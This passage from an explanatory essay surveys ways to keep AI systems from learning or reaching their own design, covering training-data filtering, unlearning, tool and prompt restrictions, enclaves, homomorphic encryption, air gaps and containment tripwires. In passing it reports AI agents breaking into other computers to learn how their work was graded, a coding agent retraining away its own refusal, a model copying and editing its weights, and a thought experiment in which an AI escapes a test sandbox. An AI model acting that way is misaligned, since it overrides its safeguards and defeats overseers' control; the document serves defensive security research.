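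O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo protections added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

Later results are mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to wanted knowledge. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject. Anthropic had less success with weapons information in 2025. Its filter reduced a model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test of harmful knowledge where guessing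 would score 25%.

*DETER* (2026) reports more discouraging results on how long the effects of filtering last. It used medicine as the unwanted subject, in models with up to about a billion weights. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, the largest filtered model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. When filtering was combined with training that pushed the model away from medical text, catching up took about 2.1 million tokens.

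The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* may come partly from the measurements. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts that questions would test. But a description of a network's architecture fits in a few pages, so a filtered model might need very little text to learn the architecture.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company filters text about AI. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complains that AI companies reveal almost nothing about their pretraining. OpenAI has said, though, that it filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for an open-weight model.

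### Removing knowledge afterwards

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so a developer might prefer to remove knowledge from a finished one. Researchers call this unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a method called circuit breaking, which also aims to suppress unwanted knowledge:

1. The developer collects one set of texts about the unwanted subject and another set about everything else.
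2. The model processes both sets, and the developer records its hidden states.
3. The developer trains small sets of extra weights in several layers. On ordinary text, the training rewards hidden states that stay as they were. On the unwanted subject, it rewards hidden states at right angles to the old ones, so that later layers can't make use of them.

Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first, but the knowledge soon returned when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia. The method had evidently kept the model from using the knowledge but had not erased it. A model could lose this protection without anyone attacking it. Irregular's coding agent, for example, erased a learned refusal when it retrained its own model, and similar retraining might bring back facts about the model's design.

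Unlearning can also fail because facts are connected. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticises methods that delete single facts but leave others from which a model could infer them. If a developer made a model unlearn how many layers it has, but not its total number of weights or the number per layer, the model could divide the total by the number per layer to recover the answer.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method of training a model so that specific knowledge can be removed later. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about viruses, only the weights in the virus group change. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations.

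In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore. Nobody has reported trying GRAM on knowledge of AI design, and Anthropic hasn't used it in any Claude model. Anthropic warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with the rest to separate. This seems likely for machine learning, which shares so much with statistics and ordinary programming.

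### Prompts, tools and search

A model that knows nothing about its design can still read about it while working. To prevent this, a developer has to control everything that enters the model's context window:

1. Write the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every conversation) without the model's size, hardware or file locations.
2. Make each tool return only the result that the task needs. Error messages need particular care. When a chip runs out of memory, for instance, PyTorch normally reports how much memory the chip has, which narrows down the type of chip.
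3. Restrict the search tool, or remove pages about the model from its results.

O'Brien and colleagues showed why the third step matters. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could use facts from the prompt that they had never learned. Models with circuit breaking did badly even though the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two protections helped against several kinds of attack, but no model withstood an attack that fine-tuned it on the subject and then supplied the abstract with each question.

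A model can still use knowledge left out of its training if a prompt supplies it, and this weakness could also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only when a model is working for a trusted user. A developer could do the same with design documents, giving the relevant pages to an agent repairing the training code but not to one answering customers' questions.

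Withholding design facts this way is easy, and the developer can change the rules without retraining the model. But a single poorly restricted tool is enough to defeat it. An agent with an ordinary web browser can read any published description of its design, and a user can also paste one into the conversation.

### Facts that the text never states

A filter can remove every sentence that states a fact and still leave enough clues to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could put such clues together.

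Researchers gave Paris the name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities, none of which named Paris or France. One example gave the distance to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. That distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, and distances from two more cities are usually enough to fix its position. But the model saw each example separately, so it had to combine them in its weights.

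The researchers trained each model on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. They added random errors to the distances and left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden ones, which would have revealed the answer. They asked questions such as which country City 50337 is in and what people commonly eat there. The models answered correctly much more often than chance, without writing out any reasoning.

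GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, so the models probably worked out the cities during fine-tuning. If so, a developer would have no written reasoning to monitor. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

The experiment made the inference easier than it would normally be. The training examples were all clues about a few hidden cities, while clues about a model's design would be scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn something complicated. But models have improved a lot since then, so the results probably understate what current ones can infer.

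In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers taught GPT-4o facts about several fictional chatbots and then trained it on sample answers from one of them. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the answers, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so. A model that had read descriptions of many real models might similarly recognise itself from examples of its own writing, although models' frequent mistakes about their developers suggest that this is often hard.

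Inference works less well for arbitrary choices. Suppose that a model knows it has 27 billion weights and a width of 5,120, and wants to work out its number of layers. In a textbook transformer, each layer has about 12 × width² weights, which gives

27,000,000,000 ÷ (12 × 5,120²) ≈ 86 layers

Qwen3.5-27B has those dimensions and 64 layers. The rule fails because Qwen's designers made the layers larger than in the textbook design and put some of the weights in the embedding tables at the input and output. A model could correct the estimate if it knew about those choices, but it couldn't deduce them from general principles.

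### What an ignorant system can't do

A developer that filtered all material about machine learning out of the training data would lose much of what it wants from a general system. A version of Claude that had never read about neural networks could hardly write training and serving code for Anthropic, as Claude does now, and would be of little use for AI safety research.

The small loss in Tice and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much ability a model would lose if design knowledge were left out of its training. Their tests covered general knowledge, school maths and following instructions, and little in them depended on knowing how to build a neural network. Their models were also far too small to do AI research, so the experiment couldn't measure a loss of that ability.

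The 2023 blog post proposes using two models. The developer would first train a model without text about AI and check it for harmful goals, then teach a copy the missing subjects under close supervision. This seems sensible if the checks work, but the copy that knows the most about AI would also be the one working on the company's code. Filtering would stop protecting the computers that hold the design once the developer taught the copy those subjects.

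Keeping sensitive ideas out of public text would avoid the need to filter them out of training data. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends that researchers send new ideas about how AI could go wrong only to the people best placed to act on them. It acknowledges that independent researchers would then find it harder to work on the most serious risks.

A capable system might also rediscover what the developer removed. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out for itself that resources are useful. Similarly, a system that knew enough mathematics could probably derive the textbook machine learning method for calculating how to adjust each weight, because that method is an application of the chain rule from calculus.

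But knowing that a method is possible is different from knowing that it works in a network of a trillion weights. People needed many years of experiments to find that out, and a system would need computing time to repeat them. It is easier for an agent with internet access, which can install a public software library and read the source code to learn how a transformer works.

### General knowledge and particulars

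A developer probably can't keep a useful general system ignorant of how neural networks work, but has a much better chance of withholding the details of one particular system.

| Knowledge | How a system could get it | Prospects for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| How transformers and training work | Textbooks, software libraries, its own reasoning | Poor |
| The design of an open-weight model | Published files and reports | Poor if the system can search |
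| The number of layers in a closed model | Internal documents, estimates from size and speed | Fair |
| Where the weights are stored | Internal documents, scripts, looking around the computer | Good if the system can't look around |
| How the developer tests and monitors the system | Internal documents, papers, signs during a test | Good for exact details, poor for general methods |

O'Brien and colleagues offer a reason to expect this pattern. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but works poorly for broad tendencies that a model can pick up from almost any text. That would explain why other researchers had found that filtering out rude or harmful text didn't reliably make models better behaved. The location of a weight file is a precise fact, but general knowledge of machine learning is spread over so many papers, courses and programs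 that filtering it out would also remove a lot of other useful text.

A developer writes most of a model's technical report after pretraining has finished, so most of the report can't be in the pretraining data. To keep design details from the model, the developer mainly has to check what it adds in later training and prompts. When an AI agent works on the training code, it leaves a record full of file names, settings and explanations. If the company trains its next model on that record, the model may learn details that were never made public.

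The 2023 blog post recommends a second, stricter category of information that even trusted AI assistants should never see, such as the exact procedures for testing them. This may be the most valuable kind of design knowledge to withhold, given that OpenAI's agents broke into other computers to find out how their work was graded. Withholding it also has little downside, since an assistant can usually do its job without knowing how it will be tested.

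Even arbitrary details stay secret only while the system can't look them up. A developer could store the weights in a folder with a random name that no model could guess, but an agent with permission to list folders would find it with one command.

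## Making code and weights unreadable where they run

An agent that finds the folder with its weights can't do much with them if it lacks permission to open the files, or if the files are encrypted and the key is on another machine. These restrictions can work even on a system that knows a great deal about neural networks, so a developer doesn't have to limit that knowledge to keep the system secure.

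### Separate machines and narrow permissions

The cheapest precaution is the kind of separation that Anthropic's engineers built for Claude. The scaffold sends each request to a serving machine, which has loaded the weights from storage and runs the network. If the reply contains a command, the scaffold passes it to a sandbox on another machine. In a well-separated service, the permissions might look like this:

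| Place | What it holds | The agent's commands | The serving program | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The user's files and the agent's own programs | Read and change | No access | Read, if the user agrees |
| Scaffold machine | Instructions, conversation log, passwords | No access | No access | A few engineers |
| Serving machine | Serving code, weights in memory | No access | Read | A few engineers |
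| Weight storage | The master copy of the weights | No access | Read | Very few, and changes need approval |

The security principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the permissions the job requires. The program that serves the model must read the weights but never has to change the stored copy, so the operator can make the storage read-only.

Read-only storage doesn't prevent copying. Anyone who can read a file can save a second version and edit that, as Fan and colleagues' model did. The service keeps using the original weights until someone replaces them, so replacing them needs to be restricted separately. If a person has to approve every new version, as Irregular recommends, an agent may be able to prepare a retrained model but can't put it into use. This would work less well if the person had so many routine updates to approve that they stopped reading them.

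Access is harder to restrict for agents that work on the serving code. If an agent writes kernels, a developer could give it tables of random numbers in place of the weights, matched in size, and test the finished kernel on the real weights elsewhere. The agent would learn the architecture without seeing the weights. But its kernel would have access to the real weights when it runs, so someone would have to check that the code doesn't also copy them somewhere.

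All of this depends on the software that enforces the permissions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also supposed to be isolated. An intruder with administrator rights on an ordinary serving machine can read the weights directly from memory, even if the stored files are encrypted, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model.

### Sealed processors

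A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to keep the weights secret even from an administrator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains how to run a language model in one. The hardware stops all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory. It also turns off debugging features, such as pausing a program to look at its data. It can produce an attestation, a signed document that identifies the code running inside the enclave.

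The attestation controls who gets the key to the weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the description of the architecture and puts them in ordinary storage.
2. The host machine starts the enclave and passes it the encrypted files.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the public key and a fingerprint of the enclave's code.
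4. A separate key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the code is an approved version, the service sends the decryption key, locked so that only the private key can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers requests through one narrow channel to the host.

Changing a single line of the code changes the fingerprint, and the key service then refuses to send the key.

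The chips that do most of the arithmetic have to be sealed too. Nvidia's H100 has a sealed mode in which the unencrypted numbers exist only in the chip's private memory. A developer can also attach an ordinary chip to a sealed processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because the data travels between the two unencrypted.

### When the intruder is the model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their system for three parties who don't fully trust one another: the company that owns the model, the customer who sends it data, and the cloud provider that runs the machines. The design protects the model, among other things, and assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave.

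An enclave's protection is, in one respect, much the same whether the attacker is a person or the model itself. The model's computations run inside the enclave, but a forward pass doesn't let the model read its weights. An agent that escapes its sandbox and reaches the host is still outside the enclave, as a human intruder on the host would be.

The agent's tools are a bigger problem, because any commands it runs in the model's enclave will run alongside the unencrypted weights. A company that promises customers privacy may want those commands to run in an enclave too, since they handle the customers' files. A second enclave for the tools would keep them separate from the weights.

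An agent may also hold permissions that a thief would have to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at a cloud company, edits one rule in the key service, and decrypts the weights. An agent that manages its developer's cloud accounts might already have permission to edit that rule. The developer could move the key service to a machine of its own, or generate the key inside the enclave and keep it there. It could also keep the key service switched off except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

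An attestation shows that the enclave is running the approved program, but not that the program is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all three parties to be able to inspect the source code, compile it themselves, and check that they get an identical program. But at Anthropic, Claude writes most of the merged code and an automated Claude reviewer checks it. If the company handled the enclave program the same way, the model would be writing and reviewing the code meant to restrict its own access. People should probably read this program line by line themselves. That seems practical, because the program only loads and runs whatever model it receives, so it can stay small and rarely has to change.

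The enclave hides the weights and architecture but not the code that serves them, since everyone can inspect that code. It also doesn't hide what an outsider could infer from the model's answers, so it would not have affected Carlini and colleagues' method of measuring a model's width.

The design also covers only the use of a finished model. During training, the weights are normally unencrypted, and one forgotten unencrypted backup can make the enclave pointless. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside an enclave as well, or destroying every unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready.

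Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed processors, so a developer shouldn't rely on the seal alone.

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stronger version for enforcing international agreements on AI. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second, secure processor that checks and encrypts everything going in or out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. The secure processor could encrypt the weights so that they worked only on particular devices. Any change to the secure processor's software would need signatures from several authorised parties, so an agent that took over one account couldn't change it.

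Petrie and colleagues want the device's whole design to be public, so that rival countries can check it for back doors. If the device worked as intended, an AI system could study the full design and still be unable to get past its protections, because they would depend on secret keys. They expected development to take several years, and in 2024 they weren't sure how secure the result would be.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

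An enclave has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the computer do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. Ordinary encryption doesn't allow this. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, explains that if you encrypt a number with the standard cipher AES, double the result and decrypt it, you get gibberish.

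A toy example shows how a different kind of encryption could work. The secret key is 1,001, and adding a random multiple of the key to a small number encrypts that number.

- 5 becomes 5 + 3 × 1,001 = 3,008.
- 7 becomes 7 + 8 × 1,001 = 8,015.

A computer without the key adds the encrypted numbers and gets 11,023. The owner of the key divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, which is 12, the sum of 5 and 7. Multiplication works too. The computer multiplies 3,008 by 8,015 and gets 24,109,120, and dividing that by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 35, the product of 5 and 7.

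This toy scheme is easy to break. Someone who knew that 3,008 stood for 5 and 8,015 for 7 could subtract 5 from the first and 7 from the second to get two multiples of the key, then look for their common factor. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow with every calculation, especially with multiplication, and would eventually make the answer unreadable even with the key. In 2009 the American computer scientist Craig Gentry found a way to reduce the error in an encrypted number without decrypting it, so that a calculation can go on as long as necessary. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a scheme in which a worker without the key can compute any function of the data but gets the result only in encrypted form.

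A neural network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, so it can in principle run under homomorphic encryption. However, rough estimates for encrypted calculation on ordinary processors range from about a thousand to a million times slower than normal. An answer that usually takes ten seconds would take almost three hours at the lower figure and nearly four months at the higher one. Special hardware can reduce the delay. Many demonstrations encrypt only the user's text and leave the weights readable, because their purpose is privacy. Encrypting the weights as well makes the calculation even slower. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption wasn't yet ready for running AI models at the scale and speed required.

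If it became practical, an agent that broke into the serving machine would find only encrypted weights. The agent could copy them to another computer and even run them there, but it couldn't read the output without the key. The key would have to be kept on a separate, well-guarded machine that decrypts only the model's output.

Encryption of this kind wouldn't stop an agent from changing the weights, because anyone can do arithmetic on them without the key. The best edit in Fan and colleagues' experiment added 0.5 to one setting in 48 layers. An intruder who knew where that setting was stored could add an encrypted 0.5 to it without being able to read it. An operator would therefore also need to check regularly that the encrypted files hadn't changed.

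### Christiano's encrypted box

Soon after Gentry's discovery, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested using homomorphic encryption to contain a dangerous AI, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). He imagines that someone has built a very capable, possibly hostile AI called Hal. Its owners want it to design a safe AI for them, and they have an automatic test that recognises a safe design. They are afraid to run Hal normally because even the heat and radio waves from its computer might let it influence the outside world.

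1. The owners encrypt Hal's program and run it in encrypted form, giving it all the information about the world that it needs.
2. Hal writes its proposed design to an output that is also encrypted.
3. The owners destroy Hal.
4. They run the test on the encrypted design and decrypt a single bit of the result, a yes or a no.
5. If the answer is yes, they run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only its output.

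The argument for its safety is that Hal, while running, would have to break the encryption to affect the world in any way that a computer could detect. Any such effect would let an observer tell the encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, which good encryption makes practically impossible without the key.

Christiano notes a gap in this argument, since the machine that handles the key might leak it through radiation or some other physical trace. He also considers the test weaker than the box. A commenter on the post doubted that people could ever verify the safety of a mind designed by a hostile superintelligence unless they could already build a safe one themselves. This seems a serious objection to Christiano's main example but not to the box, which would work just as well for a mathematical problem with one correct answer that a program can check.

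The box wouldn't keep Hal from knowing its own design. Encryption hides the program from the computer that runs it and from anyone watching, but it doesn't change what the program computes. A quine would still print its own source code, though nobody outside could read it. If Hal is given its own source code, it can study the code and rewrite itself repeatedly. Christiano expected that Hal might have to make itself smarter to solve the problem. His proposal accepts self-knowledge and self-modification and tries to make them harmless, which may be a better aim with a system too capable to be kept ignorant.

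But it gives up nearly everything that makes current agents useful. Hal can't look anything up, run a command on a real computer or answer a follow-up question. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) announced a plan to build such a box, using encryption meant to withstand any amount of computing power. The plan came from someone who had begun learning the necessary mathematics a few months earlier.

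### Whether the lattice attack breaks the box

Most modern homomorphic schemes depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A common one is learning with errors (LWE), in which the solver must recover secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small error. Designers often use a structured version called Ring-LWE, in which a few numbers determine a whole block of equations. This saves a lot of time and memory, but the structure might help an attacker.

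On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by an AI, that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had consulted, gives its running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this running time grows much more slowly with n than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that structured problems of this kind no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the unstructured versions apparently still do.

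The attack isn't practical. It needs a large quantum computer, and CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. These standards use blocks of size 256, but according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the advantage appears only when blocks are extremely large.

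CIRG assessed those standards and not homomorphic encryption, which may be more exposed to future improvements in the attack. Homomorphic schemes based on Ring-LWE typically use blocks of several thousand to 65,536 numbers, and larger blocks favour the attack. They also tend to use a single block. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson notes that the cost of the attack rises exponentially with a power of the number of blocks, which protects systems with several blocks but gives little benefit to a scheme with only one. However, block size and the number of blocks do not by themselves determine how secure a scheme is.

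*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that discoveries like this make cryptography stronger in the long run, and that attacking today's systems this way would take astronomical resources. Goldwasser helped found modern cryptography and co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. Her assessment of the present danger agrees with CIRG's.

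Another kind of attack doesn't need a quantum computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the direction of the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives a somewhat faster method for some structured problems, given other recent results. The method would be faster only for astronomically large problems, and the paper doesn't claim a practical attack.

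A developer could switch to encryption based on unstructured lattices, which CIRG regards Anthropic's other findings as evidence are secure. But unstructured lattices are less efficient, and homomorphic encryption is already too slow for large models. The developer would also have to decide early, because a thief who copies the encrypted weights now can keep them until someone finds a better attack.

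Enclaves don't depend on lattices in the same way, since a developer can encrypt stored weights with an ordinary cipher. But attestation signatures also depend on cryptography. Goldwasser mentions that AI companies have privately reported other discoveries that affect systems now in use. American officials saw no immediate and widespread threat from these, but outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect the signatures that enclaves use.

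### Scrambling the program

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Anyone can read the obfuscated program's output without a key, which isn't true of homomorphic encryption. Ordinary obfuscation replaces meaningful names with random ones and makes the order of the instructions hard to follow. This slows human readers down, but a capable language model can work through the code for longer than a person would, and can run the program to see what it does.

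Cryptographers have looked for a version with a mathematical guarantee. Ideally, someone who has the scrambled program would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by giving it inputs and watching the outputs. In 2001 a group of researchers proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses programs that output a secret when given as input any program that behaves as they do. Someone who has the scrambled program can get the secret by feeding the program to itself, while someone who can only send inputs has no such program to send.

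A weaker guarantee is possible under plausible assumptions. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The known methods are much too slow for a neural network. An agent could also still copy the scrambled program, run it and try to improve it by trial and error.

### How secure the weights are at present

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels that developers can use to measure their protection against theft. Each level is based on the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights.

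| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND strongly recommends using enclaves, where available, for SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this involves protecting against physical tampering, creating and keeping encryption keys inside the enclave, and running code that people have specified in advance, audited and signed.

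*SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the highest level into requirements for data centres. It calls for rules that let researchers work productively and that developers can update. Its existence suggests that SL5 is still mainly a goal, and no AI company appears to have shown publicly that it has reached it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so it is hard to say which lower levels they have reached.

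RAND's scale describes human attackers. Of these, an AI agent working for its developer most resembles an insider, because it starts with a valid account and a job that requires access. SL3 would therefore be the lowest level that addresses the problem. The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI suggests that parts of a leading company's network fell short of SL3. The break-in isn't direct evidence about the weights, which may have been better protected.

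The rest of the design is harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal the know-how behind AI systems and proposed five similar levels of protection for it. Some valuable ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which no enclave prevents. An agent that reads its colleagues' messages to do its job will come across such ideas without attacking anything.

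### What auditors and repairers lose

Anything that hides a design from the system can also hide it from the people responsible for the system. An enclave turns off the debugging features that would let an engineer record a model's hidden states during a conversation that went wrong. Researchers learned most of what they know about how models detect injected concepts through this kind of access to hidden states. Goworek and colleagues' search for poisoned models and the repair in Fan and colleagues' experiment needed readable weights.

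Homomorphic encryption makes even hardware faults difficult to find. If a chip makes an error halfway through a calculation, the operator sees one meaningless number in place of another. No one can notice the mistake until the result is decrypted, and they may not notice it then.

Developers can get some of this access back by approving inspection programs in advance and running them inside the seal. Petrie and colleagues similarly propose chips that would require a standard set of safety tests during large training runs. Pre-approved programs work for questions someone anticipated. After an unexpected failure, however, investigators usually need to look around, try something, and look again, and they would have to get each new program approved first.

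A developer could keep a readable copy of the weights for such emergencies, perhaps on a machine that unlocks only when several people enter their keys. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying unencrypted copies, because a thief or an AI agent would target the readable copy first.

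## Running a system on disconnected hardware

A readable copy of the weights is safest on a computer with no network connection. Engineers call this isolation an air gap, and a developer could isolate a whole AI system this way instead of just its backup. The system would run on machines in a closed building, and people would carry in whatever it needed.

An agent behind an air gap can't look up papers about its architecture, download a software library or fetch an open-weight model to train. It can't copy its weights to a computer elsewhere, and it can't open its developer's documents if they are on another network. But it keeps everything it learned in training, and it can inspect the machine it runs on and use whatever people bring in.

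The main limit of an air gap is that a neural network's weights and the code that runs them have to be on the isolated hardware, because the network can't run without them. If the agent has permission to open these files, it can study itself about as well as it could online. None of the tools that Fan and colleagues gave their model needed the internet.

Other parts of the design can stay outside.

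| Part of the design | Does it have to be inside the gap? | What could hide it there |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | File permissions, a separate sandbox, a sealed processor |
| Architecture | Yes, at least as a configuration file | The same |
| Serving code | Yes, though a compiled version is enough | The same |
| Scaffold | Yes, if the system works as an agent | A separate machine |
| Training code | Only if training happens there | Leaving it outside |
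| Chip blueprints | No | Leaving them outside |

A server that only runs a finished model doesn't need the training code, but a training cluster does, and the cluster also has enough chips to train a successor. Developers have the most reason to isolate a model during training, before they know how it behaves, but training also requires more of the model's design to be on the same network than any other stage does.

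An air gap keeps outside knowledge from a system, but it hides the system's own design only if the developer also adds barriers inside the machine. Early proposals for confining a capable AI were mostly about isolating it from the outside world.

### A box for answering questions

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to a 2011 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discusses how to contain an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle would have no robot arms or other means of moving things. Its computer might sit in a metal cage that blocks radio waves, inside a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a guard could set off. The paper recommends crude barriers over sophisticated ones because a very capable system might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't physically break through a wall.

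The paper also suggests restricting the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer would then carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, so an oracle would need at least about 505,000 answers to send out a 100-kilobyte description of its own design.

Restricting the information that goes into the system is much less promising. The paper ranks it last among its measures for limiting what the oracle knows and can say, because a superintelligent system could infer a great deal from any question, and its owners couldn't tell how much they had revealed. Even an ordinary engineering question can give away part of the design. For example, asking why layer 40 is producing errors tells the system that it has at least 40 layers.

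The paper describes giving the oracle the right motives as a more promising approach, but this could conflict with keeping it ignorant. To follow a rule such as "stay inside the box", the oracle would have to understand that it exists and where it is. A developer who relies on that rule can't also hide from the system that it runs on a particular computer.

### Barriers inside the box

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked what a container for testing such a system would need besides an outer wall. They imagined an AI about as capable as a very clever person that has learned to get high scores in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*:

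1. The AI finds bugs that let a player run any code inside the game, as human players have done.
2. It uses them to set its score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the game can store.
3. It notices that the software around the game records scores in a larger format, so a higher score is possible. It breaks out of the simulated games console and runs code on the server.
4. From the server, it finds the internet and other copies of the game.

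An air gap would prevent only the last step. By then the AI is running code on a server that may hold the AI's own program, its test results and the software that monitors it. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a container to protect log files from the AI, keep it from rewriting the hardware's built-in software, and restore the machine to a clean state after every test.

They also wanted tripwires, which are checks that shut a system down when something looks wrong. The AI should be unable to remove them or examine them closely, even if it can examine the rest of itself. This is more modest than hiding the whole design, and probably more practical, because a system doesn't need to read its tripwires to do its job.

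Their later paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), applies the idea to a data centre. Its computers would be connected to one another but not to the internet, and each would run the AI with few permissions and an enforcer program with many. A tripwire, ideally in a part of memory that the AI couldn't read, could watch for signs that the AI had modified itself.

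The 2017 paper also recommends withholding manuals for the AI's own software and hardware. Security experts usually distrust protection that depends on secrecy, but Babcock and colleagues thought secrecy would work better here because researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. That was reasonable for a system trained from scratch on video games, but a current language model has probably been trained on many such manuals before anyone tries to contain it. Babcock and colleagues also accepted that an AI able to run experiments might work out its surroundings without a manual.

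The inner barriers are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Babcock and colleagues looked up the leading products for isolating programs and found that every one had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They were especially worried about graphics chips, which run most neural networks and need complicated software with deep access to the hardware.

### Turchin's layers

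*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranges them in layers, like the defences of a nuclear power station. The station's layers are a design that fails safely, equipment that detects and stops a runaway reaction, the concrete building, and measures for the surrounding area. An air gap belongs to the third layer. Turchin thought that a developer who needed it had most likely failed already, and guessed that it might stop a hostile AI about one time in ten.

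The second layer deals most directly with access to the design. Turchin, who regards preventing unlimited self-improvement as the main purpose of confinement, suggests:

- locking the source code away and running only a compiled version, which is in a form meant for processors and not for people
- storing a trained network in memory that nobody can rewrite
- setting off an alarm when the system tries to read or change its code
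- planting fake source code as bait.

Turchin adds that an AI without access to its own code can't copy itself onto the internet. A language model would also need its weights to do this, and the program that serves the model has to be able to read them. Restricting access to the source code would therefore do little to prevent copying if the agent could open the weight files. An alarm that detects attempts to open these files seems more useful. An agent assigned to tidy a folder has no reason to open its own weights, so the developer could learn something even from a failed attempt. The alarm would be much less informative for an agent that repairs serving code, because that agent opens such files every day.

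Several weak barriers can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If each of four barriers failed one time in ten, all four would fail together only one time in 10,000. Turchin notes that a sufficiently capable system might still get through every barrier or find a way around them all. One flaw can also affect several barriers at once, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

### How much a slow connection holds back

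Turchin also proposed making an AI's program so large that it couldn't leave quickly over the available connections. This would suit a developer who needs some connection. The table shows the effect of a limit of one megabit per second on a model the size of Qwen3.5-27B.

| What crosses the connection | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The weights at two bytes each | 54 gigabytes | 5 days |
| The weights compressed to four bits each | 13.5 gigabytes | 30 hours |
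| A full written description of the design | 100 kilobytes (assumed) | 0.8 seconds |
| A configuration file | 3.13 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds |

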